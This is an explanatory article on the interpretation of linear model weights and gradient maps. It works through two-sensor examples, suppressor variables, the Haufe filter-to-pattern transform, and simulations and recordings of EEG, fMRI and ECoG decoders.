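# Filters versus patterns: why the gradients of linear models highlight noise suppression

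## Why the best linear weights do not point at the signal

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, called its weight, and adds up the products. Neuroscientists use linear models to infer from brain recordings what a person is seeing or intending to do, and psychologists use them to predict test results. The neural networks behind image classifiers consist largely of linear steps with simple non-linear functions in between.

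The weights of a linear model have to both pick up the wanted quantity and cancel whatever disturbs it. An input can be very useful for the cancelling while containing none of the wanted quantity, so a large weight at an electrode does not show that the quantity is present there. Because every input has exactly one weight, the weights are easy to mistake for a map of where the information is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, called this a widespread misconception.

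The same problem affects gradient maps, a common way of explaining neural networks. A model's gradient lists the rates at which its output changes as each input changes, and a gradient map is a picture of those rates, with one value per pixel. For a linear model with output w1·x1 + w2·x2, the rates are w1 and w2, whatever the input. A gradient map of a linear model is therefore a picture of its weights, and people can misread it in the same way.

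### Two sensors

Let two sensors record

x1 = y + e
x2 = e

where y is the quantity somebody wants and e is a disturbance that has nothing to do with it. Both vary around zero, independently of each other. In Haufe and colleagues' version, y is the presence or absence of an experimental condition and e might be the heartbeat, which is strong enough to overshadow y at sensor 1. Sensor 2 picks up the heartbeat and nothing else.

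Since x1 − x2 = y, the linear model with weights (1, −1) recovers y exactly, and it is the only linear model that does. With weights (w1, w2) the output is w1·y + (w1 + w2)·e, so w1 must be 1 to keep y at its proper size, and w2 must then be −1 to cancel e. Sensor 2 therefore needs a weight as large in magnitude as sensor 1's, even though x2 alone predicts y no better than chance.

It helps to write the recordings as a sum of two arrows:

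x = y·(1, 0) + e·(1, 1)

The *signal* is the part of the input that varies with the wanted quantity, here y·(1, 0). The *distractor* is a structured part of the input that carries no information about that quantity but overlaps with the signal. Here it is e·(1, 1), and the overlap is at sensor 1. The *filter* is the weight vector that extracts y from x, here (1, −1). The *pattern* is the direction in which the recordings move when y changes, here (1, 0). *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) presents the example in this form, using terms from Haufe and colleagues.

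An analyst who knows how the recordings arise can read the pattern off the equations, and one who has only data can compute it from covariances. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise together and zero if they have no linear relation. For a model with one output, the pattern's entry for each input is the covariance of that input with the output, divided by the variance of the output. In the example, the output is y, with variance v. Because e is independent of y, the covariance of y + e with y is v, so the entry for sensor 1 is v/v = 1. The covariance of e with y is 0, so the entry for sensor 2 is 0.

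A filter is the set of weights that a *backward model* uses to compute the wanted quantity y from the data x. A pattern is the set of weights a in a *forward model*, x = a·y + noise, which describes how the data arise from y. Haufe and colleagues proved that one formula converts the filters of any linear backward model into patterns.

### Gradient times input

The gradient of the two-sensor model is (1, −1) at every recording. Many explanation methods multiply the gradient by the input to get an *attribution*, a score for each input that is meant to measure how much it contributed to a particular output.

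If y = 0.5 and e = 2, the sensors read (2.5, 2). Multiplying each reading by its weight gives the scores (2.5, −2), which sum to the correct output, 0.5. The individual scores are much less helpful than their sum. Sensor 1's score is five times as large as the output. Sensor 2 does not measure y at all, yet its score is four times as large as the output, with the opposite sign. When the heartbeat changes to e = −2 and y stays at 0.5, the sensors read (−1.5, −2) and the scores are (−1.5, 2). Both scores have changed sign, although y and the output are unchanged.

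Kindermans and colleagues located the problem by splitting the product into filter times signal plus filter times distractor. For the first recording that gives

(2.5, −2) = (0.5, 0) + (2, −2)

The 2 and the −2 cancel when the model adds up its inputs, but both remain in a picture that displays the scores one by one. Kindermans and colleagues blamed these leftovers for the noisy look of such pictures in deep networks. They consider the right attribution to be filter times signal, which here is (0.5, 0). Computing it requires an estimate of the signal, which the weights do not supply and their method PatternNet is meant to provide.

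The gradient still describes the function correctly. If somebody adds 1 to sensor 2's reading without changing sensor 1's, the output falls by 1. But the gradient is a poor guide to the recordings, where a stronger heartbeat raises both readings together and leaves the output unchanged.

### Turning the disturbance, then the signal

Suppose sensor 2 picks up the disturbance at half strength, so x2 = e/2. The perfect weights are then (1, −2), and the sensor that contains nothing of y has a weight twice as large in magnitude as the one that does. If the wiring is reversed, so that x2 = −e/2, the perfect weights are (1, 2), so a negative sign doesn't reliably identify a cancelling input either. In general, x2 = k·e gives the weights (1, −1/k). *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, a test of explanation methods, uses this general form with free coefficients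 for signal and disturbance. The pattern is (1, 0) in all these cases. Cancellation fails only when k = 0, because sensor 2 then records nothing, the disturbance lies along the same direction as the signal, and no weights can separate them.

Now suppose the disturbance is again e·(1, 1) and the signal changes direction instead, so that y enters sensor 1 with strength p and sensor 2 with strength q. The weights must still be equal and opposite to cancel e. The filter therefore still lies along (1, −1), and only its length and sign change, by a factor of 1/(p − q). If y moves entirely from sensor 1 to sensor 2, the filter goes from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which is on the same line.

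Kindermans and colleagues concluded that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weight vector. The two-sensor case makes that conclusion look slightly stronger than it is in general. The filter has to be perpendicular to the distractor, and in two dimensions only one line is perpendicular to a given direction. With a hundred sensors and a single distractor, ninety-nine dimensions remain, so the direction of the signal also affects the direction of the filter. In any number of dimensions, the filter has to differ in direction from the pattern whenever the pattern is not perpendicular to the distractor.

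The same weights can therefore be optimal in very different situations. In each row below, x1 − x2 = y, so the filter (1, −1) recovers y exactly.

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| y + e | e | (1, 0) |
| e | e − y | (0, −1) |
| 2y + e | y + e | (2, 1) |
| e + y/2 | e − y/2 | (0.5, −0.5) |

Someone with only the weights cannot tell these rows apart. According to Haufe and colleagues, the only safe inference about the signal from two non-zero weights is that it is present in at least one of the two channels.

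In the last row, the filter and the pattern do point the same way. Here x1 and x2 are independent with equal variance, and y is their difference (e is then their average, which is uncorrelated with y). Both inputs are informative, and the usual reading of the weights is fine. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that weights used to cancel noise between related inputs would mean something completely different if the inputs were independent, because they would then pool separate pieces of information. They argue that most explanation methods assume independence without checking for it.

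### When cancelling is only partial

Real sensors also have noise of their own. Give each sensor an independent noise term with variance s, and let the shared disturbance e have variance t:

x1 = y + e + n1
x2 = e + n2

Subtracting sensor 2 still removes e, but it also brings in n2, so there is now a price for cancelling. Keep the weight of sensor 1 at 1 and write w2 for the other. The error in the output is (1 + w2)·e + n1 + w2·n2, and its variance is

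(1 + w2)²·t + (1 + w2²)·s

This is smallest at w2 = −t/(s + t). The best weights are therefore proportional to (s + t, −t). (A least-squares fit would also shrink both weights by a common factor, which does not change their direction.)

In general, the best weights are proportional to the inverse noise covariance times the pattern, and this result is a special case. "Noise" here means everything except the signal, so it includes both e and the sensors' own noise. Its covariance matrix has s + t on the diagonal and t off it. Up to a common factor, the inverse has s + t on the diagonal and −t off it. Multiplying the inverse by the pattern (1, 0) gives its first column, (s + t, −t).

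| Shared disturbance | Best weights, scaled to 1 at sensor 1 | Fraction of e left in the output | Error variance, sensor 1 alone | Error variance, both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | (1, 0) | no e present | s | s |
| t = s | (1, −0.5) | 1/2 | 2s | 1.5s |
| t = 9s | (1, −0.9) | 1/10 | 10s | 1.9s |

With no shared disturbance, the filter and the pattern coincide. As the disturbance grows, the weights move towards (1, −1), and sensor 2 becomes more useful while its weight becomes a more misleading guide to the signal. At t = 9s, including sensor 2 cuts the error variance by about four fifths.

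The pattern remains (1, 0) in all three rows because, at the best w2, the covariance of sensor 2 with the output, (1 + w2)·t + w2·s, is zero. If it were not zero, x2 would still be correlated with the error, and a different w2 would reduce the error further. This argument fails for other weights, so the pattern computed from them can be wrong.

In a two-class example from Haufe and colleagues, the average readings of the classes are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so channel 2 contains no information about the class. The noise has variance 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30. For these values, the rule gives weights proportional to (1, 2), so the best possible classifier puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel as on the informative one. In their simulated data, the class label had a correlation of 0.83 with channel 1, 0.04 with channel 2, and 0.92 with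 the weighted sum.

Haufe and colleagues say the weights can be read directly only if the input channels are uncorrelated with each other, which they say is hardly ever true of real brain recordings. Even then, the filter and the pattern are guaranteed only to have the same signs and the same zeros. For the two to be proportional, all channels with non-zero weights must also have the same variance.

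### What a ridge penalty does

Analysts often fit linear models with a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error. This keeps the weights small and helps when data are scarce. In the solution, λ adds to the variance of each sensor and leaves the covariance between sensors alone. That is just where s sits. The ridge weights are proportional to

(s + λ + t, −t)

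so a ridge penalty has the same effect on the direction of the weights as independent sensor noise that is not really there. Kindermans and colleagues noted the equivalence from the other end: unstructured Gaussian noise in the inputs acts on the weights like a penalty of this kind, and without a structured distractor the smallest weights that do the job point along the signal.

A strong penalty therefore pulls the weights towards the pattern, which may make the map easier to read, but it also leaves some of the disturbance in the output. With noiseless sensors (s = 0), plain subtraction would be perfect. Setting λ = t makes the weights proportional to (1, −0.5) instead, so half of the disturbance remains and the output, scaled to make the first weight 1, is y + e/2. Sensor 2 covaries with this output. If y and e have equal variance, the pattern computed from the output is proportional to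 (1, 1/3), with a false entry at sensor 2. An analyst who has y on record can instead compute each sensor's covariance with y itself, which gives (1, 0) whatever the penalty.

Penalties that force most weights to exactly zero do not make the weights show where the signal is, either. Suppose sensor 1 records only the signal, x1 = y, and sensor 2 records the signal plus noise, x2 = y + e. The perfect filter is (1, 0), which is as sparse as possible, but the pattern is (1, 1) because y is fully present at both sensors. Haufe and colleagues object to reading a sparse filter as a map of the signal, but they still recommend penalties when data are limited, since these can improve the estimate of y and, through it, the pattern.

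### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call an input like sensor 2 a *suppressor variable*. It is statistically independent of the target but still improves prediction, because it lets the model subtract a distractor from other inputs. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with an outcome can still help predict it through its correlation with other predictors. He chose the name because such a variable suppresses irrelevant variance in those predictors.

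The textbook formula for regression with two standardized predictors makes the effect plain. As *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* gives it, the weight of the second predictor is

(r_y2 − r_y1·r_12) / (1 − r_12²)

where r_y1 and r_y2 are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and r_12 is their correlation with each other. Set r_y2 to zero, and the weight is still non-zero as long as r_y1 and r_12 are. In the noiseless two-sensor example with y and e of equal variance, sensor 1 alone accounts for half of the variance of y. Adding sensor 2, whose correlation with y is nil, brings that to all of it.

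Later writers broadened the term "suppressor." Friedman and Wall (2005), in *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, compare Horst's definition with one that Darlington proposed in 1968, under which a suppressor is a predictor with a negative standardized weight although no predictor correlates negatively with the outcome. If x1 = y + e and x2 = −e, x2 has the weight +1, so it is a suppressor under Horst's definition but not Darlington's. If x1 = 2y + e and x2 = y + e, x2 has the weight −1 and is a suppressor only under Darlington's. Conger's 1974 revision covers both cases because it defines a suppressor by whether it raises the regression weights of other predictors. As Nazifi and Fadishei (2022) describe in *Supsim*, Friedman and Wall compared the definitions by holding the two correlations with the outcome fixed and varying the correlation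 between the predictors. Suppression occurs at some values of that correlation and not at others, so the correlations with the outcome are not enough to determine whether a predictor is a suppressor.

Martin and Haufe (2026) argue in *cc-Shapley* that older definitions of a suppressor partly contradict each other or make sense only for linear models, and they prefer a causal definition. In the two-sensor example, both y and e influence x1, which makes x1 a *collider* in causal diagrams. y and e are independent, but they become dependent once x1 is known. If x1 is 2.5, for example, learning that e is 2 tells us that y is 0.5. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that models with several inputs exploit this conditional dependence. They use "suppressor" only for inputs with no statistical association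 with the target, whereas Martin and Haufe also apply it to inputs that are informative on their own.

Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their model, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A healthy patient who has eaten 100 units of carbohydrate therefore has an expected reading of 125, the same as a diabetic patient with an empty stomach. To tell them apart, a good linear predictor of diabetes gives carbohydrate intake a negative weight, even though intake is unrelated to diabetes in this model.

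## Weight maps of brain decoders and their conversion into patterns

Brain researchers have reason to look at the weights of a linear model because each weight corresponds to a place in the head. In electroencephalography (EEG), each channel measures the voltage at an electrode on the scalp. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), each channel measures how the blood supply responds to neural activity in a small block of tissue called a voxel. A *decoder* uses the readings from all channels to guess what a person is seeing or doing, such as whether they are imagining moving their left or right hand. A linear decoder has one weight per channel, so researchers can draw the weights on a picture of the head.

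An older kind of analysis compares one channel at a time with the experimental condition, which directly produces a map. A decoder combines channels, so it can cancel noise and detect weaker signals, but it outputs a prediction, and researchers often want a map as well. According to Gotsopoulos and colleagues (2018), a typical approach is to plot the weights, or the weights multiplied by the input. These plots have names such as "importance map" and "sensitivity map". For a linear decoder, the weights multiplied by the input are the same as gradient times input.

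The wording of the question can cause confusion. In the course slides *Interpreting predictive models in terms of anatomically labelled regions*, Schrouff asks "Where in the brain is the information of interest?" and restates this as a question about which areas contribute most to the model's prediction. The heartbeat sensor example shows that these are different questions.

Haufe and colleagues gave the example of a surgeon who has to remove brain tissue without damaging a certain function. A decoder's weights could mislead the surgeon, because a region with a large weight may have nothing to do with the function, and a region with a small weight may be involved in it. Even a correct map of where a signal is present does not prove that the function depends on that tissue. Weights that cancel noise are useful in a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, because there the decoder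 only has to be accurate. The journal *NeuroImage* chose the paper by Haufe and colleagues as its best of 2014.

### The conversion formula

Part of the argument was already in *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* (Parra, Spence and colleagues, 2005), which described how a weighted sum of electrodes can strengthen a signal or remove interference. If two neighbouring electrodes both record a source s, each with its own independent noise, the weights (1, 1) add the two copies of s and double the ratio of signal power to noise power. A weighted sum can also subtract an interfering source, as in the two-sensor example. A real filter has to do both with a single set of weights, and Haufe and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a weight how much of it serves each purpose.

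Parra and colleagues also derived a pattern, by taking the decoder's output as given and finding the pattern that, multiplied by this output, reproduces the recordings with the smallest squared error. Haufe and colleagues derived the same pattern from a simpler requirement.

Let x be the vector of channel readings. A decoder may have several outputs, so let W be the matrix with one filter in each column and s = Wᵀx the vector of outputs. The aim is a forward model

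x = A·s + r

in which the columns of A are the patterns and r is the residual, the part of the recordings that A·s leaves over. The requirement is that the residual be uncorrelated with the outputs. Only one matrix satisfies it:

A = Cov(x)·W·Cov(s)⁻¹

This is the Haufe transform. The proof assumes that all variables have zero mean and takes the covariance of both sides of the forward model with s. The residual is uncorrelated with s, so Cov(x, s) = A·Cov(s). Since s = Wᵀx, the left-hand side is Cov(x)·W, and multiplying by the inverse of Cov(s) gives the formula. The inverse exists as long as no output is a linear combination of the others. Conversely, if A is defined by the formula, the covariance of r = x − A·s with s is Cov(x)·W − A·Cov(s), which is zero. So every linear decoder with linearly independent outputs has exactly one forward model of this kind.

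The requirement concerns only the decoder's outputs and assumes nothing about the brain. For any filters, even random ones, some A meets it. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a pattern belongs to a real neural signal. If a decoder has extracted half signal and half heartbeat, the formula correctly gives the distribution of that mixture over the channels. Haufe and colleagues recommend checking how accurately the decoder predicts new data before interpreting its pattern.

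The earlier two-class example, with class averages of (±1.5, 0), noise variances of 1.02 and 0.15, a noise covariance of −0.30 and best weights proportional to (1, 2), shows the formula at work. To get Cov(x), add the spread between the classes to the noise. With equally frequent classes, this adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1 and nothing elsewhere, so the rows of Cov(x) are (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying by the filter (1, 2) gives

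channel 1: 3.27 − 0.60 = 2.67
channel 2: −0.30 + 0.30 = 0

The variance of the output is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be.

The correlations with the class that Haufe and colleagues found in their simulated data follow from the same numbers. In theory, the correlation is 1.5/√3.27 = 0.83 for channel 1 and 1.5/√2.67 = 0.92 for the weighted sum. For channel 2 it is exactly zero, so the 0.04 in the data is sampling error. With the cut-off at zero, channel 1 alone misclassifies about 7% of recordings. Including channel 2 in the weighted sum lowers this to about 1%, even though channel 2's entry in the pattern is zero.

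Skipping the covariances and using the pseudoinverse, the standard substitute for an inverse when a matrix is not square, gives the same misleading map here on a different scale. The pseudoinverse of a single filter is the filter divided by its squared length, so in this case it is (0.2, 0.4). Plain inversion does work if the decoder has as many linearly independent outputs as there are channels, because the outputs then account for the recordings completely and leave no residual.

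The factor Cov(s)⁻¹ matters only if there are several outputs, since with one output it just divides by the variance. Suppose a decoder has outputs for hand and foot movements, and the two tend to rise together. A channel that reflects only foot movement will then also covary with the hand output, and Cov(s)⁻¹ removes this indirect covariance from the hand pattern. It can't do so for processes that have no output of their own. If attention rises whenever a stimulus appears, the pattern for the stimulus will include channels that reflect attention. Haufe and colleagues accept this because those channels are statistically related to the stimulus. Unlike patterns of a well-extracted signal, weights can also be large at channels that are unrelated to any process of interest.

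Channels can also be time intervals. Suppose a decoder distinguishes trials with a stimulus from trials without one by comparing the voltage after the stimulus with the voltage before it. Both intervals may get large weights, and someone who reads the weights as a map could conclude that the brain responded to the stimulus before it appeared.

### When the filter and the pattern agree

For one output, the pattern is proportional to Cov(x)·w, where w is the filter. The filter and the pattern therefore lie along the same line exactly when w is an *eigenvector* of Cov(x), meaning that multiplying w by the covariance matrix only rescales it. This is true of every filter when the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

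Haufe and colleagues' rule that a filter and its pattern can agree only if the channels are uncorrelated is a little too strict. In Parra and colleagues' example, two electrodes both record s, with equally strong independent noise. The channels can be very highly correlated because they share s, yet the filter and the pattern are both (1, 1). The two agree whenever the filter is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, but this exception is of little practical use, because checking it means multiplying the filter by the matrix, which already gives the pattern.

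### Structure coefficients

Statisticians in psychology and education had been dealing with the same problem in regression, under another name. Nimon, Zientek and Thompson (2015), in *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*, define a *structure coefficient* as the correlation between a predictor and the model's predicted outcome. For a least-squares regression, this equals the predictor's correlation with the actual outcome divided by R, the correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes. In the two-class example, the structure coefficient is 0.83/0.92 = 0.90 for channel 1 and zero for channel 2.

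With a single output, a channel's entry in the pattern is its structure coefficient times the channel's standard deviation, divided by the output's standard deviation, so the two measures differ only in units. Haufe and colleagues cite none of the work on structure coefficients and seem to have come to the idea from signal processing.

The regression literature offers somewhat different advice. Nimon and colleagues recommend reading the weights and the structure coefficients side by side, because the mismatches are informative. A large weight with a small structure coefficient indicates a suppressor. A small weight with a large structure coefficient indicates that the predictor carries relevant information that the model attributes to other, correlated predictors. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, go further and argue that a variable's "importance"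 has no meaning until someone specifies a measure of it. They partly blame the habit of relying on weights on statistics software, which prints them by default. In brain imaging, *A Bayesian spatial model for neuroimaging data based on biologically informed basis functions* also reports structure coefficients because a large weight may belong to a suppressor.

### A simulation with a known answer

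With two channels the correct map is obvious, so Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid, placing the signal themselves. The signal's pattern had two blobs of opposite sign, in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor had blobs in the upper left and upper right corners, so it overlapped with the signal only in the upper left. The signal's strength over time was the class label plus random noise, while the distractor's was unrelated to the class. Each recording was 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% further noise. The further noise was correlated across channels, in a different random way in each dataset. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each.

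On each dataset, they trained three versions of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier: one with no penalty, one with an L1 penalty, and one with a ridge (L2) penalty. The L1 version penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. They chose the strength of both penalties by cross-validation on held-out parts of the data. The table gives the correlation of each resulting map with the true pattern.

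| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Patterns computed from the three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |

The weights of all three classifiers had a blob of large, mostly negative values in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. The classifiers needed those channels to subtract the distractor from the upper left corner. The blob was very stable across datasets, so a statistical test would have correctly declared its weights significantly different from zero. Significance testing therefore wouldn't remove the blob from the weight map, because a channel can have a non-zero weight without containing any signal.

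Elsewhere on the grid, the weights varied more between datasets than the patterns did, because weights depend on the noise, which was different in each one. Haufe and colleagues also report that, in practice, even recordings from one person in one session often yield quite different filters but fairly stable patterns. They conclude that averaging patterns across datasets is easier to justify than averaging filters.

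The map of channel-by-channel correlations made the signal look weak in the upper left corner, where it was as strong as anywhere else. Correlation divides by the channel's total variation, which the distractor had inflated there. Covariance avoids this error because it does not divide by that variation.

These conditions favoured patterns because the data were constructed to follow a linear forward model, the signal and the distractor were independent, and there were about sixteen samples per channel. The result shows that the formula works when its user has extracted the signal well, but not that patterns from real decoders are correct.

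### A resting person and a macaque

The true pattern is unknown in real recordings, but for EEG, physics allows a partial check. Electrical activity at one spot in the brain spreads through the head and reaches all electrodes almost instantly, and contributions from different spots add up. A linear forward model therefore accurately describes how EEG arises, and the pattern of a localized source must look like the voltages that source would produce on the scalp.

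Haufe and colleagues used a five-minute recording from 59 electrodes on a person sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed. They extracted the five components with the strongest alpha rhythm, an oscillation at 8 to 13 cycles per second that appears when parts of the brain are idling. For each component, they searched a model of the head for the single point source, or *dipole*, whose scalp voltages best matched the component's pattern. They did the same with the filter, but warned that fitting a source to a filter makes no physical sense.

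The best-fitting dipoles had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the filters. The dipoles fitted to the five patterns were all in plausible places. Two were in the central region, one on each side, where the motor system has a rhythm of this kind, and three were towards the back of the head, where the visual system has one. All five filters had their largest weights at central electrodes, even for the three components that came from the back. The dipoles fitted to the filters were at the very surface of the brain, and Haufe and colleagues remark that they would have been in the skull or the skin if the search had extended that far.

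The comparison is good evidence that filters are not maps of sources. The evidence for the patterns is somewhat weaker than it looks from the near-perfect numbers. A pattern that matches a dipole is physically possible, and the locations agree with what was already known about these rhythms, but nobody had independently measured where this person's alpha activity came from.

In the fMRI example, an electrode in the primary visual cortex of an anaesthetized macaque recorded electrical activity while a scanner recorded the blood response in the surrounding tissue. The analysis computed two sets of weights, one for the electrical activity at various frequencies and time lags and one for the voxels, to maximize the correlation between the two weighted sums.

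In this case the filters looked noisy but were not badly misleading. Their largest weights were around the electrode, at a lag of about five seconds and at high frequencies, where earlier research would place the link between neural activity and blood response. The patterns were smoother and followed the anatomy, with values that stayed large along the layers of the cortex and fell off quickly across them. Over time, the pattern had a clear peak at five seconds and a dip at about fifteen, in line with other studies. The conversion therefore made a roughly correct map more believable, judged by the researchers' existing expectations. This is the weakest of the three demonstrations, but it supports Haufe and colleagues' claim that signals and disturbances overlap in fMRI as well as in EEG, where the head blurs sources together.

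### Sparse weights and strong penalties

Adding a penalty does not ensure that the weights can serve as a map, though many analysts hope it will. A zero weight means only that the decoder does not need that channel, which may still record the signal, so a sparse filter can have a pattern that covers many channels.

A filter can also have many non-zero weights when few channels record the signal. Suppose that only one of 64 channels records it, and that a disturbance much stronger than the channels' own noise affects all 64 equally. The best filter then has a weight of about 1 at the informative channel and about −1/63 at each of the others, because it estimates the disturbance by averaging those 63 channels and subtracts the average. All 64 weights are non-zero, although the pattern has only one non-zero entry. An analyst who believes that few channels contain the signal should therefore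 apply the L1 penalty to the pattern instead of the filter. Haufe and colleagues show how to do this by regressing the channels on the decoder's output. In their simulation, the penalty made the patterns slightly worse with 1,000 samples and slightly better with fewer.

A ridge penalty does pull the weights towards the pattern, as the two-sensor case showed. In the simulation, it raised their agreement with the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, although Haufe and colleagues insist that regularization (fitting with a penalty) does not make weights interpretable. Their appendix gives the general formula. With a penalty of strength λ, the weights of the two-class decoder are proportional to

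(Cov(x) + λ·I)⁻¹·d

where I is the identity matrix and d is the difference between the class averages. As λ grows, it swamps the covariances, and the weights become proportional to d, which is the true pattern. The pattern that the Haufe transform computes from those weights, meanwhile, becomes proportional to Cov(x)·d, a version of the true pattern smeared out by the correlations between channels. For the two-class example this gives the following values, with each vector scaled to 1 at channel 1.

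| Penalty λ | Weights | Pattern computed from them | Correlation of output with class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 0.92 |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | (1, −0.05) | 0.89 |
| 1.35 | (1, 0.2) | (1, −0.08) | 0.84 |
| very large | (1, 0) | (1, −0.09) | 0.83 |

The true pattern is (1, 0) in every row. As the penalty grows from zero to very large, the computed pattern goes from right to wrong and the weights go from wrong to right. The false entry of −0.09 looks negligible only because channel 2 varies so little. In the last row, channel 2's correlation with the output is −0.43. The decoder in that row ignores channel 2 and predicts no better than channel 1 alone.

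The claim that penalties don't help is therefore too strong if taken literally, but it is quite sound as practical advice. Analysts normally choose λ to make predictions accurate, and this value is well below the one at which the weights turn into the pattern. In the simulation, weights fitted with such a λ were still far worse than any of the computed patterns.

Solving the formula for the filters gives W = Cov(x)⁻¹·A·Cov(s), so an analyst who knows something about the pattern can build that knowledge into the decoder. van Vliet and Salmelin (2020), in *Post-hoc modification of linear models*, did this with EEG recordings of people reading pairs of words, and the decoder had to estimate how strongly the two words were associated. They trained an ordinary decoder, split its weights into the three factors, and changed the factors separately. Among other things, they concentrated the pattern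 on the time around 400 milliseconds after the second word, when the brain's response is known to depend on word meaning, and blended in patterns from the other participants. Multiplying the modified factors back together produced more accurate decoders. These changes would have been hard to make to the weights directly, because the weight at 400 milliseconds also depends on whatever noise it has to cancel.

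### What a least-squares decoder adds to the map

Ordinary least squares fits the weights by minimizing the squared error, without a penalty. If c is the list of covariances between each channel and the target y, the resulting filter is w = Cov(x)⁻¹·c. Put this into the Haufe transform, and Cov(x) meets its own inverse:

a = Cov(x)·Cov(x)⁻¹·c / Var(s) = c / Var(s)

The pattern is proportional to c, the covariance of each channel with the target. Training the decoder multiplies c by an inverse covariance matrix, and the conversion cancels this by multiplying by the covariance matrix. Linear discriminant analysis, the classifier in the two-class example, is a special case of least squares, so its pattern is proportional to the difference between the class averages. Subtracting (−1.5, 0) from (1.5, 0) gives the same pattern, up to scale, without training a decoder.

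Haufe and colleagues themselves say that, for interpretation, such a decoder offers nothing beyond the old one-channel-at-a-time analysis. Their simulation supports this for logistic regression too, although the equality is only approximate there. The plain covariance map did as well as the six sets of patterns they computed, with no significant difference between any of them.

The decoder does improve prediction, which makes it possible to tell from a single recording what a person is seeing or intending. Given even a single informative channel, it can use any number of uninformative ones to reduce the noise. It cannot recover a signal that is missing from every channel, because if all the covariances in c are zero, all the least-squares weights are zero too. Its accuracy on new data is also useful because it measures how much linear information about the target the channels contain together,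 which no channel-by-channel map can show.

The *searchlight* method maps this accuracy across the brain. It trains a small decoder on the voxels around each point and plots how well that decoder predicts. A high value means that there is information somewhere in that neighbourhood. The map is coarser than a pattern, but reading it does not require interpreting weights.

The conversion can also give a map that simple covariances can't. The alpha-rhythm recording had no recorded target, because nobody knew in advance what the five components were doing from moment to moment. The analysis had to extract the components before their covariances with the channels could be computed. Penalized decoders are another case, because their converted maps no longer exactly equal the covariance map. They are common in brain imaging, where, as van Vliet and Salmelin note, a recording often has more measurements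 per trial than trials, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. But if the target was recorded, the covariance map is still available, and the penalty doesn't distort it.

Covariance maps favour channels with large fluctuations, so an artefact such as muscle activity can dominate the map if it is much stronger than the neural signal and happens to correlate slightly with the task. Haufe and colleagues suggest looking at correlations in that situation, even though correlations did worse in their simulation. Correlation maps, however, understate a signal that is masked by a strong disturbance, so the better choice depends on which problem the analyst has more reason to expect.

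## How far weight maps and patterns can be trusted in brain data

In Haufe and colleagues' 64-channel simulation, the distractor was six times as strong as the signal. They chose that ratio to show what can go wrong with a weight map, so the simulation does not show how often weight maps go wrong in practice. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) objected that such examples are specific cases with a weak signal, and tested weight maps under a wider range of conditions.

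### An artificial signal in a real recording

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda used electrocorticography (ECoG), which records from electrodes inside the skull. A patient with epilepsy rested for five minutes with closed eyes, and 38 of the 64 electrodes gave clean recordings. They cut the recording into trials and randomly labelled each one A or B, though the patient was at rest in both. They then added an artificial response, a smoothed rectangular bump lasting about a second, to some of the channels in the A trials. The resulting data had real noise and a signal whose location was known.

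The number of channels with a signal ranged from 2 to all 38, and the height of the bump ranged from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the average B trace. For comparison, they estimated that this ratio reaches about 10 in real ECoG data and that typically only 2 to 20% of channels respond selectively to a stimulus such as human faces.

They trained two linear classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM) maximizes the gap between the two classes. Sparse multiple kernel learning (MKL) treats each channel as a group and favors solutions that use few groups. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the resulting maps and the added signal, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

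| Level of detail | SVM | Sparse MKL |
|---|---|---|
| One value per channel and time point | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| One value per channel | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Channels without a signal ranked highly only when the added signal was weak, and this happened less often with MKL than with the SVM. Even with a weak signal, they were unlikely to be among the top ten. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concluded that, in most cases, a channel without a signal is unlikely to get a high weight.

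The 0.84 is weak evidence because random weights would also score well. Each channel's value is the average absolute value of the SVM's 1,001 weights for that channel. With random weights, this average would be roughly the same on every channel, and such a flat map has a cosine of √(k/38) with a signal that is equally strong on k of the 38 channels. Over the values of k in the study, this cosine averages 0.69. The 0.66 in the first row is better evidence, because the weights keep their signs there and random ones would score about zero. Many of the settings were also easy, and the SVM made no errors in 38% of them.

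A stronger signal can improve the weight map of an SVM. If the SVM can separate the classes completely, its weights point along the shortest line between the two clouds of trials. When the clouds are far apart compared with their width, that line runs almost from centre to centre, which is the direction of the pattern, and cancelling noise then brings little benefit. A stronger signal would not improve a least-squares map, because doubling the signal leaves the direction of the best weights unchanged.

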